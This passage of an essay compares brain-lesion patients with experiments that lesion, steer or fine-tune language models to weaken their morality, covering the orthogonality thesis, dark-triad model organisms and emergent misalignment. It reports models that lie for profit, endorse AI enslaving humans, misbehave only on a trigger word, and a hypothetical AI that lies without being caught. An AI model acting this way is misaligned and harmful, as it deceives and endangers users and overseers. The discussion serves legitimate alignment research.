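Damage or training might be able to target this shared component. But the probes show only that a model represents moral content, and even EVR could recognize and discuss moral problems very well. When the researchers extended the method to dilemmas, they likewise found that the models represented the conflict between two moral concerns, not a decision about what to do.

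Brain damage is also a poor model of how developers usually change a network. The nearest human equivalent is probably a person whom bad company slowly corrupts. A stroke destroys tissue regardless of the tissue's function, whereas developers choose the examples for further training. Someone who wants to remove a model's scruples can include ordinary tasks among these examples, so that any loss of skill raises the training error. If the result is bad, they can go back to a saved copy and try again. Removing scruples without reducing skill should therefore be easier in an artificial network than in a brain.

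Because researchers can save copies of a model, they can also give it the same tests before and after they change it. This removes a major uncertainty in the human cases, since nobody tested EVR before his tumor began to grow.

Patients with vmPFC damage have lost a function, but the AI that people fear most would competently pursue the wrong goal. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* gives the example of a system that is supposed to learn that lying is bad but in effect learns that getting caught is bad. To lie without getting caught, it would have to plan ahead and keep track of what other people know, whereas the patient EVR could not keep a job.

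Psychopathy may be a better comparison here, but the results of the 2004 experiment have two possible explanations. The participants who kept pressing for losing numbers may have been bad at learning from losses, or they may have minded losses less than other people do. In the second case, nothing was wrong with their learning, and only their preferences were different. An AI with a faulty learning process might do badly at many tasks, whereas one with different preferences could do well at all of them.

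Language models also learn in a different order from people, including the Iowa patients A and B, who were injured as babies. Small children learn not to hit people years before they can discuss ethics, whereas a language model takes in an enormous amount of writing about right and wrong before anyone trains its conduct. A badly behaved model is therefore likely to know the rules even if it never learned to follow them. In that respect it would resemble EVR more than A and B, who never developed mature moral reasoning.

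Sutskever doubts that anything in human life corresponds to pretraining. In his view, a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data an AI model is trained on and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that AI makes. If he is right, even children injured at birth are an imperfect guide to what a network can learn without acquiring good values.

### The orthogonality thesis

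Some people argue that intelligence and values are separable without using evidence from brains. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the perpendicular axes of a graph. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. On his view, a machine far more intelligent than any person could have counting grains of sand as its final goal.

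Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. He finds support for the thesis in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth without being motivated to act on any of them. But the thesis could hold even if some moral beliefs do motivate, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them.

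In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. Someone who denies this for a particular goal has to believe that no efficient system with that goal is possible, even if a society spent a million years trying to build one. Armstrong also argues that any goal a person has ever had is compatible with at least human-level intelligence, and people have included saints, serial killers and crowds who enjoyed public executions.

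In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a stronger form of the thesis, in which an intelligent agent pursuing a strange goal faces only the difficulty of achieving that goal. For example, if aliens offered a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many.

These arguments are about which minds are possible. They don't show what kind of mind a particular training method will produce, or whether anyone could change its values later without harming its abilities. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal. Armstrong regards it mainly as a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

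How neatly a trained network separates its values from its abilities depends on how it is built. The discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests the term "well-factoredness" for this property. A network could lack it even if the orthogonality thesis is true, because being able to build a network with any values doesn't mean those values can be removed after training without affecting its abilities.

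Brain injuries add almost nothing to the case for the orthogonality thesis. EVR is a poor example of an intelligent agent with an unusual goal, because he seems to have wanted what other people want but was bad at getting it. A healthy, clever criminal would be a better example. Armstrong's list of scientists with very different morals includes Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with mail bombs. Human cases cannot do much to refute the thesis either. Bostrom considers human minds a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, so even if intelligent people were usually kind, intelligent machines might not be.

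The injuries are more useful for thinking about how trained networks are built. EVR's brain had learned both skills and norms before the injury affected them so unequally, so the same could plausibly happen in an artificial network, though his case does not show how likely that is. His case also suggests how to test a network. A model's answers to moral questions are weak evidence of how it will act, and exam scores are weak evidence that its abilities are intact. Researchers who make a model behave worse should also give it long tasks with little supervision, the kind of work EVR failed at. If the model still does them well, the change has separated its values from its capability more completely than the injury separated his.

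## Lesion experiments on language models

Researchers have disabled the parts of language models that produce moral verdicts and the parts that produce language. Others have made models behave worse by training them further or by amplifying some of their internal activity.

### What a fair test needs

If a model approves of theft after a researcher disables some of its units, the damage may have made it worse at everything, with the decline showing first on moral questions. Bullinaria found that general damage to a large network can destroy some patterns and spare others, so even an untargeted lesion might look selective.

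Researchers need random lesions of equal size for comparison, preferably in the same layers, or stages of processing. If removing ten chosen units impairs the model's moral answers and removing ten random ones has no effect, then it matters which units were removed. But a random lesion that has no effect doesn't show what general damage would do. A stricter control would enlarge the random lesion until it impairs the moral answers just as badly, and then compare what else each model has lost.

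Researchers should test moral judgment, conduct and general capability separately, before and after the lesion. A test of conduct should give the model a job and something to gain, for instance by having it sell a car with a hidden defect. Tests of capability should include long unsupervised tasks as well as exams. Researchers should also test nonmoral judgments, because a model that no longer calls theft wrong may also have stopped making other negative judgments, such as calling the weather bad.

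Finally, the researcher should choose the units with one set of examples and test the lesion on another, because some units will look important in the first set only by chance.

### The heads that move a moral answer

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) met several of these conditions in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They studied 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download. The models are small by current standards, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. Half had only been pretrained, and the other half had also been trained to follow instructions.

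The lesions removed attention heads. Each layer of a language model contains multiple heads, and each head brings information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. For example, one head might carry information about the word "stealing" to the end of a sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three words or word pieces. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs concern prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), taste (trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion) and evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it). Descriptive pairs, such as one about a harvest after good or bad weather, involve no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five people who did not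 know the study's purpose rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed on which version was better and on the kind of standard involved. That left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 about the other four norms and 40 descriptive.

The model reads a phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is", and its verdict is the score

S = P(approving words) − P(disapproving words)

where each P is the total probability that the model gives to 14 possible next words, such as "right" and "acceptable" or "wrong" and "bad". The difference in S between the two versions of a pair measures how strongly the model prefers the better one.

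To find the heads behind this preference, the researchers ran each model on the worse version of a pair but replaced one head's output with its output from the better version. If the score rose, that head contributed to the preference. They tested every head this way on 73 older moral pairs and 32 neutral ones, and picked the ten in each model whose effects differed most between moral and neutral pairs. They then tested these heads on the 227 new pairs.

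A careless analysis would have found morality almost everywhere. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the neutral ones, simply because nearly all effects were larger there. Liga and colleagues therefore calculated how each pair's total effect was divided among the heads:

share of head h = |e_h| / (|e_1| + |e_2| + … + |e_n|)

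Here e_h is the change in score from copying head h, and n is the number of heads in the model. If the ten chosen heads were specialized for morality, their share would be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about tents and party hosts.

Heads selected for their effect on moral answers mattered just as much for prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence when the prompt contained "morally", and slightly more for these other norms than for morality when it did not. The heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on the other norm pairs was 1.00 with the word (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The ratios for single models ranged from 0.70 to 1.22, and no model was a clear exception.

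The heads' share was about a fifth larger on the pairs about other norms than on the descriptive pairs. The descriptive pairs were all about things, so this difference doesn't show that the heads specialize in judging conduct. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs, which don't involve judging conduct, as on the norm pairs. The heads seem to help the model evaluate things in general, and especially what happens to people.

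### What removing the heads did

Copying shows that a head can change a verdict, but not that the verdict depends on it. Liga and colleagues also removed the ten heads by replacing their output with its average, and compared the effect with that of removing 20 random sets of ten heads. The table gives the median percentage of the model's preference that disappeared, with the figure for random heads in parentheses. These figures use a logarithmic version of the score, except in the last two rows, where the model answers "A" or "B".

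| Task | Moral pairs | Pairs about other norms | Descriptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a phrase ending in "is morally" | 28 (2) | 34 (3) | 28 (2) |
| Complete a phrase ending in "is" | 26 (2) | 30 (2) | 23 (1) |
| Say whether something is good or bad | 30 (3) | 35 (4) | 30 (4) |
| Choose between the two versions | 24 (5) | 21 (7) | 13 (5) |
| Say which version contains a given word | 7 (5) | 6 (6) | 7 (6) |

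Removing the ten attention heads weakened moral verdicts far more than removing random heads did, but it also weakened verdicts about manners and harvests. The effect appeared again in 400 one-sentence scenarios that the researchers had not written themselves but took from ETHICS, a public collection of moral test questions. Half described acceptable acts, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half described unacceptable ones, such as smothering a baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between the two halves by 37 to 39 percent, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent.

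The lesioned models still distinguished acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones nearly as well as before. With "morally" in the prompt, the median model scored a randomly chosen acceptable scenario above a randomly chosen unacceptable one 90 percent of the time before the lesion and 86 percent after it. The lesion weakened the models' verdicts much more often than it reversed them.

The last row of the table tests an ability that needs no evaluation, finding a word in one of two short phrases. Removing the chosen heads affected this ability about as little as removing random ones. The test is a reasonable control for choosing between two options, but it is very easy and does not test whether the lesioned models could still do arithmetic, write a program or follow a long argument. In two of the smaller models, removing the chosen heads wiped out both the ability to find the word and the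 ability to choose the better version. Removing almost any ten heads broke these two models, so their moral failures are not evidence about morality.

Liga and colleagues state that they did not measure behavior, and judging a phrase is very different from acting. Choosing between two versions of a phrase is a little closer to conduct, but it depended less consistently on the ten chosen heads. On moral pairs, disabling those heads did more harm than disabling any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models.

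The models contained some information specific to morality. When they had to complete a phrase with what it was "a matter of", 81 to 92 percent of the time they favored the standard that the human raters had named. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers found a direction in the internal activity for moral words. In seven of the eight, removing this direction or replacing it with the direction for another standard weakened the moral preference by 2 to 11 percent, and weakened the other preferences less or not at all. In four Llama models, removing a few hundred neurons chosen for a moral difference had a similar effect, lowering the moral preference by 5 to 9 percent.

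Liga and colleagues wrote further pairs that differ only in who would suffer. In one, a driver leaves either a child's seatbelt or their own unfastened. Removing the same neurons weakened both verdicts about equally, so the neurons seem to respond more to the danger than to the wrong done to someone else.

Nobody has found a part of these models whose removal impairs moral verdicts but spares others, except for effects of a few percent. This recalls the proposal that the vmPFC values everything on one common scale. But EVR's verbal judgments remained sound even though his conduct did not. In the lesioned models, verbal judgments weakened, and nobody tested conduct. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of moral knowledge than to a re-creation of acquired sociopathy.

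### Simulated aphasia

Lesioned models can be compared more directly with patients who have aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, because clinicians have detailed lists of its symptoms. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, the researchers took five models with about a billion weights each and set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. Another AI model checked the damaged models' answers for 21 symptoms, along with 6,000 texts from people, five sixths of whom had aphasia.

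Damage to the attention components had similar effects to damage to the feed-forward components, which process each word's information separately. At least one symptom appeared in 57 percent of answers after attention damage and 59 percent after feed-forward damage. Feed-forward damage led somewhat more often to vague or formulaic answers that drifted off topic. Damage in the last third of the layers had almost no effect.

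The damaged models' symptoms did not combine the way patients' symptoms do. Meaning was unclear in 45 percent of the human texts but only 14 percent of the models' answers, and trouble finding words appeared in 22 percent of the human texts and 0.3 percent of the answers. The models' main symptom was getting stuck repeating themselves, which happened in 43 percent of their answers and 11 percent of the human texts. In a smaller sample checked by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model answers did. Some lesions did resemble one type of aphasia more than another, as earlier studies had reported, but the resemblance was small compared with the differences.

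The effect of a lesion also depended on the model's size. In a model with 7 billion weights, disabling a component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the researchers had to damage several layers at once to produce any. A failure to find a selective deficit in a large model may therefore mean only that the lesion was too small.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted search. The experimenters trained a program to recognize several kinds of speech, including Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Then they disabled attention heads until the program classified the answer as the type they wanted, and restored every head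 that was not needed for the effect. This worked in 54 of 66 attempts. In the other 12, the model produced garbled text unlike the speech of any patient.

Three further results suggest that these lesions were less selective than they appear from the Cinderella story alone. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared about half of their heads, three times as many as expected by chance. On new prompts, the models showed the intended type of aphasia in only one of 184 answers. The lesions also did broad harm. The lesioned models typically answered 4 of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition correctly, compared with 8.5 before. On exam questions about world history and general facts, the probability of the correct answer typically fell by more than half.

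The search had found whatever damage made one answer look right. Someone who searches thousands of randomly damaged networks can similarly find one that convincingly resembles a brain-injured patient. A lesion chosen because it makes a model endorse theft in one story could be just as misleading.

Steering, which adds a direction to the internal activity of an undamaged model, worked better than lesions on new prompts. The experimenters averaged a model's activity while it read patients' speech, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the model's activity while it wrote. On new prompts, the program classified 67 of 153 answers from steered models as the intended type of aphasia, compared with one of 139 from the same models with lesions.

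Removing the aphasia direction usually damaged the lesioned answers further instead of restoring normal speech. It changed the classification of 53 of the 54 answers, but 52 of those 53 became garble. Removing a random direction changed the classification almost as often. Without this random control, the experimenters could have mistaken the changes for a cure.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* summarizes a study by Yang and colleagues that reports a closer match with people. Lesions in models that handle both images and text reproduced the errors that individual patients made when naming pictures. Early damage made the models fail to respond, later damage made them choose words with the wrong meaning, and the latest damage made them invent words. Naming a picture is a much narrower task than telling a story, so more kinds of damage may reproduce a patient's errors.

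### Dark traits through training and steering

Psychologists call three related traits the "dark triad": Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. Two studies shifted models toward these traits, then looked at which kinds of bad behavior appeared together.

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, training them a little further on small sets of personality questionnaire items answered as an extremely Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person would answer them. The smallest set had 36 items. The researchers then tested the models with a different questionnaire, 20 moral dilemmas and a game in which the player can mislead someone for profit.

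The three traits rose together, whichever one the researchers had trained. Even models trained to be psychopathic or narcissistic scored highest on Machiavellianism. Models trained on all three approved of 44 percent of harmful acts that no common moral theory would justify, up from 22 percent before. They also lied for profit more often, an average of 1.4 times in three opportunities, up from 1.0. But the models' ratings of their own ability to understand other people's emotions did not fall, and those of the narcissistic models rose.

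The models rated their own skill at reading others and were not tested on it, so their resemblance to the familiar picture of a callous person who reads others well may not reflect actual skill. Lulla and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models were of limited general use and followed instructions poorly, because the training had overfitted them to short questionnaire answers. These models are therefore poor examples of bad values with intact ability.

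Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered one model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, without changing those weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features. To choose features, they had the model answer questionnaires as a manipulative person and as a kind one, and looked for the features that differed most between the two. They amplified three of these, labeled as manipulation, disregard for society's expectations, and acting without consequences.

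The model's average score on 12 short scenarios about everyday conduct rose from 1.38 to 2.15, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher scores mean worse choices. It became much more likely to report a colleague's error for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work. Its callousness score on a questionnaire rose from 1.8 to 3.7, while its rating of its own understanding of emotions fell only from 3.9 to 3.5. Unlike the fine-tuned models, it did not become more deceptive. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception use different pathways in the model, perhaps because developers have trained models especially hard against lying.

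The evidence for this separation is thin. Part of it comes from the game about misleading someone for profit, in which steering did not change the model's answers. But the answers also stayed the same when the researchers instructed the model to be a ruthless manipulator, even though that instruction pushed its scores on the scenarios nearly to the maximum. The game is therefore not a good test of deception. The scenarios about deception are better evidence, but there are only two. Steering left both scores at the minimum, while the instruction must have raised them, given how high the average was.

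Berg and Lulla also amplified three features they had found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". The model's self-descriptions became darker, but its choices in the scenarios did not change. So a feature with an alarming label does not necessarily control conduct, and a model's self-description is a poor guide to its choices.

The study did not amplify random features for comparison or test general capability. Amplification also seemed to have a limit, because the model gave usable answers to only three of the 12 scenarios when the researchers amplified five features instead of three. All these tests, like those of the fine-tuned models, require a rating or a choice in an imaginary situation, so they resemble the interviews that EVR passed more than the jobs he lost.

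### Emergent misalignment

The best-known change in a model's conduct came from training on computer code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, which it did more than 80 percent of the time. But it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a woman who was tired of her husband hire a killer.

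On a set of selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, meaning answers that were harmful or contrary to what its developers wanted. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Another model scored the answers and excluded incoherent ones, so the misaligned answers were not just nonsense from a damaged network.

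Comparison models that learned to write secure code in otherwise similar training did not turn malicious. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security, so insecure code alone does not explain the change. Betley and colleagues suspect that the change depends on the intention the examples imply. A model that repeatedly sees an assistant covertly harm its users seems to learn to be that kind of assistant.

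The effect does not require training on code either. The researchers instructed a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the lists, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. GPT-4o then also gave misaligned answers, especially to questions in the same format as the training lists. Other groups trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been through pretraining, so it does not depend on undoing earlier training in good behavior.

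Training changed these models without removing any part of them, so they are more like a person corrupted by bad company than a patient with a lesion. The change was also partly reversible. In work that Betley and colleagues cite, fairly little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples were on a different topic.

The effect on capability is less clear than the effect on conduct. The researchers tested a model from the Qwen family every ten steps during its training, and it kept getting better at the coding task while its misalignment grew. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their code before they began to differ in their other answers. Even so, stopping early would not have been a simple remedy, because the coding skill was still improving when the misalignment appeared. These results cover only the skill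 that the training taught, and do not show whether the model remained as good at mathematics or at a week's unsupervised work.

### Two readings of the result

Different kinds of good conduct may be linked. If teaching a model one bad habit brings on many others, those habits probably share something inside the network. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found such a shared component, a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active in unrelated conversations. Other groups reduced the misalignment by subtracting similar directions from the model's activity. Teaching a model one good habit might then improve many others.

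Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to be disastrous, accept this as a small piece of good news. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that it makes fairly weak AI more useful than they had expected. But they give two reasons why it may not help with superintelligence. First, the direction inside the model probably corresponds to something that usually accompanies goodness, such as respect for social consensus, and a very powerful system that pursued that instead of goodness might do terrible things. Second, a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it, just as a chatbot can advise against encouraging someone's delusions and then encourage them.

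Different aspects of good conduct are partly separable in language models. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The other models complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly malicious. This is a double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and avoiding malice in general, and a researcher who tested only refusals would have missed the worse change. People can also weaken a model's refusals with little change in its scores on standard tests.

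The other reading of emergent misalignment is that conduct can shift while skill remains. The best support for this may be a version of the experiment in which the model behaved badly only when the request contained a particular word. Otherwise it seemed normal, so learning to behave badly had not erased its good conduct, and the same weights supported both. Patients with vmPFC damage cannot switch between good and bad conduct in this way.

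The two readings are compatible, since good habits could be tied to one another and only loosely tied to skill. If the habits share a component, they would be easier to separate cleanly from skill, because someone who wanted a capable model without them could target that component instead of removing each habit in turn.
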